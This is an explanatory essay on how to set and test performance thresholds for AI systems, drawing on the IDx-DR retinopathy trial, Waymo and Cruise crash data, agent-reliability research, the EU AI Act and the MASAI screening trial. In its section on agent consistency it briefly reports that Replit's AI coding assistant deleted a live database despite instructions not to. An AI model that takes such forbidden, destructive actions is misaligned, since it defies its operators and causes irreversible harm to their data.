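In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its authorisation shows how a fixed threshold works in practice and how easily people can misread the result.

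*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Staff who had never photographed an eye took a four-hour course, then took two pictures of each eye and submitted them to the system. The system reported that the patient had more than mild disease, that the patient did not, or that the pictures were too poor to tell.

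Certified photographers then took much more detailed images of the same eyes. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images by majority vote, without knowing the system's answers, and the trial treated their grades as the correct answers. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial. To prevent interference, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

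The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The designers fixed two numbers for each in advance. The trial had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less and a specificity of 77.5% or less. It also had endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, calls performance thresholds. These endpoints reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, so practical limits on the size of the trial helped determine them.

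| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct results** | 173 of 198 with the disease (87.4%) | 556 of 621 without it (89.5%) |
| **Estimate after statistical adjustment** | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| **95% confidence interval** | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| **Level the trial had to rule out** | 75%: ruled out | 77.5%: ruled out |
| **Endpoint** | 85%: estimate above, interval not | 82.5%: estimate and interval above |

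(The adjustment was needed mainly because the researchers had deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, to find enough people with the disease.)

The trial met its own criteria for success, because both intervals lie above the levels it had to rule out. Abràmoff and colleagues also write that the system exceeded its 85% endpoint for sensitivity. The estimate is above 85%, but its interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect at least 173 of 198 cases about one time in five.

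The interval has to clear the limit because, if a regulator looks only at the estimate, a system exactly at the limit passes about half the time, however large the trial. Worse systems are also more likely to pass under that rule if the trial is small, so a company with a mediocre product would do best to test it on as few people as possible. With 20 patients, a system that truly catches 75% of cases has a 23% chance of finding at least 17 of them, which is 85%.

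Requiring the whole interval to lie above the limit reverses that incentive, but then either the trial must be larger or the system must score higher. To show a sensitivity above 85% with 198 patients who had the disease, IDx-DR would have had to detect about 179 of them, or 90%. If its sensitivity stayed at 87.4%, the trial would have needed roughly 800 people with the disease. A regulator should set the limit at 75% if it would accept that sensitivity, and require the stronger evidence only if it needs 85%.

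Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 40 had no grade from the reading centre and 33 had pictures that the system rejected as too poor. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the system had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would fall to 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which still excludes 75%. Ten of the 33 people with poor pictures had the disease. The FDA's labelling tells doctors to retest such patients or send them to a specialist.

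The FDA also considered the consequences of errors. The system missed 25 people with the disease, but it caught 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a missed case. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Fewer than half keep to the recommended schedule, so the alternative to IDx-DR was often no examination. These are good reasons to accept a sensitivity of 87% here, but they wouldn't apply to a fast-growing cancer.

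Patients also can't judge how far to trust a result from sensitivity and specificity alone. In the trial, 73% of the people the system flagged had the disease, but nearly a quarter of all participants had it, partly because of the extra recruitment. In a clinic where a tenth of patients have the disease, the system would flag about 87 people with it and 84 without it among every 1,000 patients, so only about half of the positive results would be correct.

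### How many clean trials a threshold needs

IDx-DR's limits allowed it to miss up to a quarter of cases, and a trial of 900 people was enough to test them. Stricter limits need far more data. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not affect the chances of another. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

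(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and as high as 0.1% after 3,000.

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the tester allows failures, the test has to be longer:

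| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 0.21 per 1,000 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 0.32 per 1,000 |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 0.48 per 1,000 |
| 10 | about 17,000 | 0.59 per 1,000 |

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials, but it often rejects good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has one-tenth of the maximum allowed failure rate, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. If the test runs for 4,740 trials and allows one failure, the chance of wrongly rejecting the same system drops to 8%. For an expensive product, the extra 1,745 trials are probably worth running.

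The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting. Suppose a company plans to require 2,995 trials without a failure, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 4,740 trials. A system exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The probability rises further if the company keeps extending the test after each failure. The company also can't fix the fault and continue the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

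For the hospital with a 1% limit on errors, 299 scans without an error would be enough. Direct testing is infeasible for rare catastrophes. By the same arithmetic, a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one device.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applied this to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars that drove day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. (Waymo's 220 million miles would therefore fall short even with no deaths at all.)

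The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. But a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would then pass half the time. At 99%, the distance rises to about 420 million miles.

A test run without a death only shows that the death rate is below some limit. To measure the rate to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would take even longer to test because deaths would be rarer. Injuries and crashes are much easier to test for because they are more common, with 77 injuries and 190 crashes reported per 100 million miles. A few million miles without one are enough to set a useful limit on its rate.

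The EU's figure is even stricter. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving nonstop. No manufacturer can do this before release, so regulators have to rely on other evidence, such as simulation, component tests and records of less serious crashes, and then check the death rate once large fleets are on the road.

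### When the calculation breaks down

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the system will face in use. Both assumptions often fail, usually in ways that favour the developer.

Suppose a company tests its scan reader on 3,000 scans, ten from each of 300 patients, and finds no errors. If the system reads either all of a patient's scans correctly or all of them wrong, the company has effectively run 300 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1% rather than 0.1%. In less extreme cases, *n* scans with *m* from each patient are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between errors on the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 scans are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the bound is 0.55%.

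The FDA's conditions for devices like IDx-DR forbid companies to assume that several samples from one patient are independent unless they can justify it. This lack of independence is easy to miss in software testing, because a computer can quickly generate thousands of slightly different versions of a test case. If they all depend on the same ability, they provide little evidence about the system's other abilities.

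Independence also matters when engineers try to avoid long tests. One method in the JRC's guidance is to split a rare failure into several more common ones that must happen together. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its laser scanner both miss the person, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. Engineers can then test each sensor with about 30,000 trials without a miss, instead of testing the whole car with 300 million trials without a collision.

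But fog can blind both sensors at once. If the scanner also fails in one of every 100 cases in which the camera does, both miss one pedestrian in a million, which is a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. The two tests of 30,000 trials would give the same results either way. So the method saves a great deal of testing only if there is good evidence about what makes the sensors fail together.

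An unrepresentative test can do just as much damage. Suppose a scan reader errs on one in 10,000 clear images and one in 50 blurred ones. If 1% of the test images are blurred, the measured error rate is 0.3 per 1,000, well below a limit of one per 1,000. In a hospital with older machines, where 10% of images are blurred, the rate is 2.1 per 1,000. Testing on more images with the same share of blurred ones would make the company more confident in the 0.3 figure, which would still be wrong for that hospital.

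IDx-DR had a similar problem. It caught 87% of cases in its trial, while an almost identical system had caught 97% on a laboratory dataset, so the share of missed cases was about four times as high in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons. The experts in the trial saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did, whereas in the laboratory they had judged the same pictures as the system. Novices took the system's photographs in the trial. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which left less room for a favourable selection.

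A developer can reduce the problem by testing each kind of case separately and weighting the results by how often each occurs in use. The JRC recommends this for simulated driving, but warns that crash data are hard to break down by the conditions in which a particular vehicle will operate. These frequencies can also change after approval, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a taxi company expands to a city with snow.

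### Average success and consistency

An AI system that reads scans usually gives the same answer when given the same image twice, but AI agents, which carry out tasks such as changing code or managing a database, often produce different results when they repeat a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's average success rate doesn't show this inconsistency.

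Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs across 100 tasks. Agent A always completes 80 of the tasks and never completes the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task on any run. If a company needs a task done correctly five days in a row, A will do so for 80 of the tasks, while B has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) for any given task.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A's average consistency over all tasks is 1, and B's is 0.36.

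How much consistency matters depends on how the system is used. If the company knows which 80 tasks A is good at, it can give A only those. But if somebody can easily check the result, B may be more useful, since three attempts at any task give it a 99% chance of at least one success. B is more dangerous where a single bad run does lasting harm. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

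The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Besides consistency, they measured how well agents coped with faults and rephrased instructions, and whether the agents' stated confidence matched their results. They kept harmful actions out of the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get a good average. A threshold for agents should also keep harmful actions separate from the overall score, and should state whether it applies to a single run or to every run of a task.

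IDx-DR also had a consistency test, in which operators photographed 24 patients ten times each. The system gave 23 of them the same answer every time, which would score 0.985 on the agent measure. But a consistent system also repeats its mistakes, so if IDx-DR misses somebody's retinopathy today, photographing the same eyes again tomorrow will probably not help. The FDA's argument that later screenings will catch missed cases therefore depends mainly on the disease becoming easier to see.

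### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Nobody can count the failures that matter most for a frontier model, because a developer can't release it a thousand times and see how often terrorists use it to build a biological weapon. Companies have therefore mostly based their thresholds on what a model can do rather than on the harm it is likely to cause.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the probability of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. A capability threshold names an ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with making a weapon, and requires additional safety measures once a model has it. (Some laws also use the amount of computing power that went into training,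 which Koessler and colleagues consider suitable only as a first filter.)

In principle, the developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the steps by which a model could lead to harm and works out which ability would push the risk over that limit. Finally, it chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit and tests models for the ability.

A hypothetical example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a company will let its model add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a successful biological attack, and that 100 people a year would attempt one, each with a one in a million chance of success without AI. The model could then double each person's chance, to two in a million, and stay within the limit. If 1,000 people would try, it could raise each person's chance by only 10%. Nobody knows how many people would try, and no laboratory test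 can detect a change from 1 to 1.1 in a million.

Capability has become the stand-in for risk mainly because testers can measure it, for example by checking whether a model helps untrained volunteers complete difficult laboratory steps. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve.

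A developer that sets no risk threshold has no principled reason for accepting one level of ability and rejecting the next. Without a limit set in advance, it can also easily find reasons why its latest model is safe enough. But a company that wants to release a model can understate its risk estimate to get below the limit, which is harder to do with a test result. Koessler and colleagues accept both points. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting risk thresholds, since the public bears much of the risk.

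A model's capability can overstate or understate its risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one company monitors its users and the other lets anyone download the model. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities. By the rule of three, a model that fails all 100 attempts at a dangerous task could still have a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers may also be worse at getting results from the model than a determined user with several months to spare.

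Capability thresholds spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy linked specific capabilities to specific safety measures. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies could define these thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. Koessler and colleagues found at the time that companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. More companies have published safety frameworks since then, but a framework doesn't necessarily set such limits.

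### The AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy"

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many used in medicine, education and policing, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't define that level numerically. A single figure for all of these systems would make little sense, because the tolerable error rate for sorting job applications differs from the one for detecting tumours. However, the Act doesn't give figures for individual uses either.

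It also does not specify what to measure. "Accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task, not only the share of answers that are correct. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that the requirement leaves open: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the limit. IDx-DR's results show how much each choice matters.

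The system gave the right answer for 729 of 819 patients, or 89%. A program that labeled every patient healthy would have been right for 76% of them without finding a single case, and its accuracy would be even higher for a rarer disease. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy, and point out that a program that never reports melanoma could score about as well in the general population. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would show that such a program detects no cases.

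Somebody then has to decide how many false alarms are worth one more detected case, because testing can't determine this. IDx-DR missed 25 cases and raised 65 false alarms. Suppose another version missed only 10 but raised 130. Its overall accuracy would be lower, at 83%, but it would do less harm if a missed case is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

Using different test data could have changed IDx-DR's sensitivity from 87% to 97%. With a limit of 85%, the system passes if only the estimate has to be above the limit, but fails if the whole confidence interval does. A developer who makes all four choices after seeing the results can present a weak product as appropriately accurate without stating anything false.

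The Act does limit this freedom. Developers must document their measures, explain why they suit the system, and report the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. They must also take account of the state of the art. But in most cases they assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and a company that follows it once it is officially adopted will be presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe procedures and let developers set the limits. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks, though it is unclear whether any are being developed.

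Regulators still have time to fill the gap, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). The rules for driverless vehicles offer a possible model. A footnote in them gives manufacturers an indicative figure and lets them use another measure if they can justify it. Regulators could publish similar figures for common uses such as reading scans, along with the measure, the kind of test data and the required confidence. Developers could depart from these if they gave a good reason before the test.

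## Comparing a system with people

A regulator that requires an AI system to do at least as well as people has to decide which people. The hospital could compare the scan reader, which gets 3% of scans wrong, with the average doctor who reads scans, a competent doctor who is rested and follows the guidelines, its best specialist, or the whole process it uses now. Suppose that in this process two doctors read every scan and a third decides when they disagree. If each doctor erred independently on 5% of scans, the majority would be wrong on 0.7%. But doctors tend to get the same difficult scans wrong, so the process would have a higher error rate, say 2%.

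| Comparator | Error rate | Does a system with a 3% error rate pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 5% | Yes |
| Competent doctor | 3.5% | Yes |
| Existing process with two or three doctors | 2% | No |
| Best specialist | 1.5% | No |

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen argues that an AI system only has to outperform whoever is available, which will usually be an average person and in remote areas may be nobody. Nielsen is right about a village without a radiologist, which gains nothing from comparing the system with the best radiologist in the capital. But the available person often works inside a process that catches mistakes. A hospital that replaced its three doctors with this system would raise its error rate from 2% to 3%, even though the system outperforms the average doctor.

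Evaluators should usually compare an AI system with whatever it will replace. If it replaces only the second of two doctors who read each scan, the hospital should compare its whole process with and without the system. The best specialist is a relevant comparison only if that person could read all the scans. A competent doctor is also a useful comparison, because patients can reasonably expect competence even where the average doctor falls short of it.

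### Waymo's record

Few AI systems have been compared with people in as much detail as Waymo's driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, but the interval was wider (39% to 99%) because such crashes are rare.

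The company has since driven much further. Waymo gives figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, which count every crash regardless of who caused it:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

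(The counts follow from the company's percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they reflect only the chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.)

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, found that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91% less often than human drivers do, so most of these crashes probably involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind.

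Some outcomes are still too rare to judge. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, and chance could easily explain that difference. Deaths are rarer still. Judging them would take 275 million miles even if there were no deaths, and the distance covered here is just short of that. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

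### Making the comparison fair

Waymo's researchers adjust the figures for human drivers to account for most of the ways a comparison like this can go wrong. They leave out motorways, because Waymo has driven little on them and human drivers crash less there per mile. They count only passenger vehicles, and they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

Human crash rates vary widely by city. By Waymo's estimates, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with three per million miles would have 55% fewer injury crashes per mile than San Francisco's drivers and 54% more than Phoenix's. Waymo's overall reduction of 82% is weighted toward San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of its miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco but 65%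 in Los Angeles, so a regulator in Los Angeles should use the local figure.

Unlike most errors, under-reporting makes people look safer than they are. Driverless car companies must report even minor crashes to the federal regulator, while the police never hear about roughly 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo therefore divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

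Counting crashes per mile can also mislead. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits somebody after 100 miles has done as well as each of them, but dividing crashes by miles makes it look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by counting the vehicles in crashes, both for human drivers and for its own cars.

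Time of day is harder to adjust for, because official figures don't show how much people drive at each hour. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses commercial traffic data instead to compare 127 million Waymo miles with people driving in the same places at the same times. Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury (interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with serious or fatal injuries (78% to 100%).

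One objection to this adjustment is that it gives Waymo credit for outperforming drunk and exhausted drivers. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends are roughly three to six times the average, partly because of the dark and partly because more drivers are drunk or exhausted. The credit is reasonable if Waymo's cars replace those drivers, but less so if its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi. However, the effect is moderate. Scanlon and colleagues estimate that people with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population. Undoing the whole adjustment would reduce the 82% to between 69% and 75%.

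### Criticisms of Waymo's figures

Waymo is measuring its own safety, which is an obvious concern. Its crash reports are public, though, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) used them for an outside check. From the crashes that companies reported from 2021 to 2024, the study counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to the company's own figure.

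The 68% reduction depends on judgements about which crashes a person would have reported. But the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 136 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted, to cancel it out. The results for single cities are less certain. They range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller reduction in San Francisco may come from inconsistencies in what counts as reportable.

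IIHS could not do the same for other companies, because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which doesn't show how often a company's cars crash. Waymo's record is therefore no evidence that driverless cars in general are safe.

Modern equipment may also explain part of the Waymo cars' record, which is the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen warn about. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from recent model years. The newer human-driven vehicles had about 20% fewer claims than the average for all human-driven vehicles, so better equipment explains only a small part of the difference.

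Koopman objects that every software update can make the past record a worse guide to the future. Waymo replies that researchers have always pooled different versions of safety technology, and that it tests each release separately before using it. The pooled figure measures how the cars have affected road safety so far, but it can't show that the latest version is safe. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so a version in use for eight weeks would cover about 16 million miles. Human drivers would have only three or four serious-injury crashes over that distance, too few to detect anything but a drastic change.

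Koopman also wants driverless cars to avoid crashes that are somebody else's fault. Waymo's table includes such crashes, so it is a better guide here than a count of only the crashes where Waymo was to blame. But it doesn't show how many of the 88 rear-end crashes the cars could have prevented, for example by braking more smoothly.

Waymo's data support a stronger reply about extra traffic than the one it gives. The company writes that total driving would have to rise by over 80% before its service led to more crashes. But with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, each mile that Waymo takes over from a human driver prevents enough injury crashes to offset those from about 4.6 additional Waymo miles. The calculation looks less favorable to Waymo if the passengers come from buses and trains, as Koopman fears.

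The most important objection, from Streetsblog, is that crash figures leave out other dangers, such as blocking emergency vehicles or driving past school buses. This objection would stand even if the crash data improved.

### Cruise and the school buses

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also had good averages. In September 2023 it reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A few days later, on 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

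On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted in a criminal case that it had given the federal regulator a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

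One crash provides almost no evidence about a failure rate, but it can reveal a fault in every car that runs the same software. The regulator could reasonably stop the cars until the company had found and fixed the cause. The average matters in deciding how long to stop them, because if the cars really are safer, each month without them means more harm on the roads. The 65% figure came from only a million miles of driving, so it was weak evidence about serious injuries. The second reason for the suspension is harder to weigh against an average, because every comparison with people relies on the company reporting its crashes honestly.

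American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. After a software release on 20 August 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on. Waymo had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what others on the road would do, and it then calculated that some of the stopped cars were in the bus's way. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

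Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September and installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December its safety board looked at the problem again, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, including some after the update. The district asked Waymo to stop driving on school-day mornings and afternoons.

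One of the later cases, in Austin on 12 January, had a different cause. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The assistant was partly at fault, but is part of the system that Waymo operates, just as the third doctor is part of the hospital's process.

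Six vehicles passed the bus that morning: one Waymo and five cars driven by people. This makes Waymo look less unusual, but comparing failure rates would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met. If Waymo's cars had met 10,000 stopped buses and passed 24, they would have failed 0.24% of the time. If they had passed 24 out of 500, the rate would be 4.8%.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and police don't see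 every violation.

The crash figures don't reflect any of this, because nobody was hit. It also wouldn't have made much difference if the cars had passed fewer buses than human drivers do. Waymo's board had the figures for human drivers and still ordered a recall. A known fault that the company can correct is worth correcting however well the cars perform on average, and Koopman's conditions include one to that effect.

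A company can also correct a fault without taking its cars off the road. When Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might enter closed construction zones on motorways, it restricted motorway driving until it had a remedy, according to NHTSA. It tightened its weather limits after a similar problem with flooded roads. Such measures remove most of the danger while keeping most of the benefit. The Austin school district was asking for a similar measure.

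### The British and German standards

Two well-known national standards lead to different conclusions about Waymo's illegal passes of school buses. One, from the German ethics commission, requires a positive balance of risks compared with human driving. Koopman and Widen note that the commission also accepted risks that technology can't avoid, as long as the balance is positive. Under this standard, Waymo's 841 fewer injury crashes would far outweigh the 24 illegal passes, none of which led to a collision, although the company could hardly call a software fault unavoidable.

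Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The statement must also aim for a positive balance, meaning that British roads are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and was still preparing them at the start of 2026. It planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

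The two comparators can lead to different decisions. Suppose drunk, tired and reckless people drive 10% of all miles and cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else drives 90% of the miles and causes 60% of the crashes, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. A self-driving car that crashes at 80% of the average rate would pass the German test but fail the British one.

The British test is also easier to apply to a single event, because it doesn't require 271 million miles of data. A careful and competent driver waits for a school bus, so a car that doesn't wait fails the test, even if five ordinary drivers didn't wait either. British courts already judge human drivers in much the same way.

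Comparison with careful drivers is harder to use as a test of overall safety, however, because no official figures show how far careful drivers travel or how often they crash. Waymo gives this as a reason for comparing its cars with all drivers. In simulations, it uses a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the road. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of real fatal collisions started by another party, the modelled driver would have avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%. This lead is much smaller than Waymo's lead over real drivers. Waymo is still unlikely to do worse than careful drivers on the road. Even if impaired drivers caused a third of the 58 serious crashes in the human benchmark, the remaining 39 would be 13 times Waymo's three.

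People can also disagree about what a careful driver would have done. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the model compares reactions once the child appears, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly because children were arriving at the school and parked cars blocked the view.

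### Non-inferiority and the MASAI trial

Waymo's researchers have to adjust for roads, places and hours because nobody assigned passengers to human or computer drivers at random. A medical trial can assign people at random. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, randomly divided more than 105,000 women into two groups of almost equal size. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk and medium-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. Random assignment makes the groups likely to be similar in age, health and other characteristics, including those nobody measured.

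The trial compared the whole existing process with one that combined AI and radiologists. The AI system reduced the number of readings by 44%. With a reduction that large, a health service might be satisfied if the new process was about as good as the old one. A trial can show that one process is not much worse than another, though it can't prove that the two are exactly equal.

Such a trial is called a non-inferiority trial. Before it starts, the researchers choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept. Afterwards they calculate the confidence interval for the difference and check whether its unfavourable end stays within the margin. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small trial will almost always find none. If 20 cancers are missed in each of two equal groups, the difference is zero, but the interval still includes the possibility that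 the new process misses up to 86% more.

MASAI's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterwards. Their rate is a better test than the number of cancers found at screening, because a process can find more cancers by picking up slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. The margin was 20%, so the trial had to rule out a rate more than 1.2 times that of normal practice.

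| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Interval cancers per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the normal rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its criterion. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

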